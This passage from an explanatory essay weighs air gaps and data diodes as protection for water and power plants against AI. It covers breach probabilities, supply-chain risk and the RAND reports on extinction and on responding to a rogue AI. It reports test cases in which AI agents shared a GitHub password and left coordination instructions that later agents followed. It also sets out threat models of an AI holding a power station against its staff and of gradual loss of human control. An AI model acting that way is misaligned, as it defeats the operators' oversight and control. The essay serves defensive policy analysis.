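An attacker who wants ten particular plants, such as the ten that supply one city, has a far harder task. If the breaches are independent, the chance of compromising all ten in the same year is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 10^17. But the ten plants may share a supplier. If intruders have a 1 percent chance of compromising that supplier each year, and its next update then infects every customer, the chance of compromising all ten is about 1 in 100.

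| What happens within one year | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| At least one of 100 independent plants falls | 87% |
| Any ten or more of the 100 fall | 1 in 29,000 |
| Ten named plants all fall, independently | 1 in 10^17 |
| Ten named plants all fall through one shared supplier | 1 in 100 |
| The same, but each plant has an even chance of catching the bad update | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ten named plants all fall through two suppliers, with five plants each | 1 in 10,000 |

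The second row applies to an attacker who wants widespread damage but doesn't care where. The chance is still small, but much higher than for ten named plants. The last two rows show what owners can do about a shared supplier. Even a mediocre check at each plant cuts the risk a thousandfold, as long as the plants check separately. If they all use the same scanner, it will probably miss the same file everywhere.

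Code that enters plants in different months could be set to cause damage on the same day, although every month of delay gives staff another chance to find it.

AI makes it harder to assume that breaches at different plants would be independent. Copies of one model are likely to try similar tricks, so a message that deceives staff at one plant may well work at the next. The copies may also help each other. iTnews reports that in AISI's tests, one Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub password so that other agents could use the account, and left instructions for coordinating. Thubron adds that later agents found the instructions and followed them. Installing the same AI at every plant would create another shared weakness, because the AI would already have access without breaking in.

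Keeping control of a physical system is much harder than damaging it. Suppose an AI tries to keep a power station supplying its data centre against the wishes of the station's staff. A program carried in on a USB stick might keep the generator running for a while, but it couldn't deal with a problem its author hadn't foreseen, such as a blocked fuel filter, or stop a worker from opening a breaker by hand. The AI would need continuous readings, a way to send new commands, and people or robots to do repairs and deliver fuel.

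An air gap, or a data diode that only lets data out, obstructs saboteurs like those behind Stuxnet only until their code is inside. It keeps obstructing an AI that wants lasting control, because running a plant requires constant responses to new events. People can still carry messages for the AI, but it would need their cooperation every day, and any of them could stop.

### Extinction and emergency measures

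In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They judged this extremely difficult but could not rule it out. The AI would need to aim for extinction, be integrated with key physical systems, keep operating without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people so that they helped it or failed to notice it.

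Isolation directly affects only an AI's integration with physical systems. Indirectly, it also makes it harder for an AI to do without human maintainers, because an AI that can't run power stations needs people to supply its computers with electricity. Isolation doesn't change the AI's aims or its ability to persuade. An attack with an engineered pathogen might not require control of a power station or waterworks, so a country could isolate its infrastructure perfectly and still face that threat.

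RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three ways governments could respond to an AI that had already spread around the world: shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disables computers, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. It finds serious problems with all three.

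Shutting down the internet would be less destructive if water and power plants were isolated from it, because they could keep running. If the plants depended on the internet, a government might wait too long to shut it down. Air gaps would do little against an electromagnetic pulse, which could damage electronics whether or not they were on a network.

Others would rather isolate the AI itself. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask organisations that develop, run or test models capable of cyberattacks to keep them disconnected from the internet by default. They also call for an international body to set containment standards, and for organisations to record and publish failures.

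Keeping the AI itself disconnected would protect plants that have no barriers of their own, and would stop it from sending messages to strangers. But it could still influence the people who test it, and code it wrote could leave the building with their approval. Developers who sell access to their models also can't keep them disconnected. According to the letter, some models will stay online, and organisations should limit what those models may do because nobody can yet predict their behaviour well. Isolating plants would still be worthwhile, since a plant's owner can't make every developer comply.

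### Whether owners will give the access away

Sceptics of isolation can argue that even a working data diode may not matter, because owners may hand over control long before an AI needs to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more generally that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. It argues that as AI replaces people in those roles, people lose influence over these institutions even if no AI rebels or breaks into anything, and anyone who holds back from using AI is at a competitive disadvantage.

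A water company might go through the same process in small steps. It starts by using AI to predict pump failures, then lets the AI recommend set points. After two years of good recommendations, the manager allows the AI to enter them directly at night to save on staff. Experienced operators retire, and the company doesn't replace them. Each step saves money and has a good safety record behind it, but by the end the AI has lasting control of the pumps and nobody remembers how to run them without it.

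Suppose that each year 5 percent of the plants that still exclude AI start allowing it. After ten years, about 40 of the 100 plants would have AI inside, even with no break-ins. At the 2 percent annual rate in the earlier example, break-ins would affect about 18 plants over the same period. Both rates are invented, but a few plants changing their policy each year could easily matter more than the strength of the barrier.

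Critical infrastructure may resist this pressure better than other industries. Many water and electricity networks are local monopolies, so a company that keeps AI out of its control room won't lose its customers to a rival. Regulators can also let the company recover the cost of extra operators through its prices. But a regulator that compares companies' costs could reward the ones that automate, and a city short of money may automate its control room even without competitors.

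Vaughan prefers disconnection to regulation because laws come too late, international agreement is unlikely, and an operator can unplug a cable without anyone else's consent. But the next manager can just as freely plug it back in, or buy an AI agent for the control room. His first rule can rely on hardware, since a data diode stays one-way under new management. No similar hardware enforces his second rule, so to make it last, a regulator would have to write it into operators' licences and send inspectors to check what software the plants are running.
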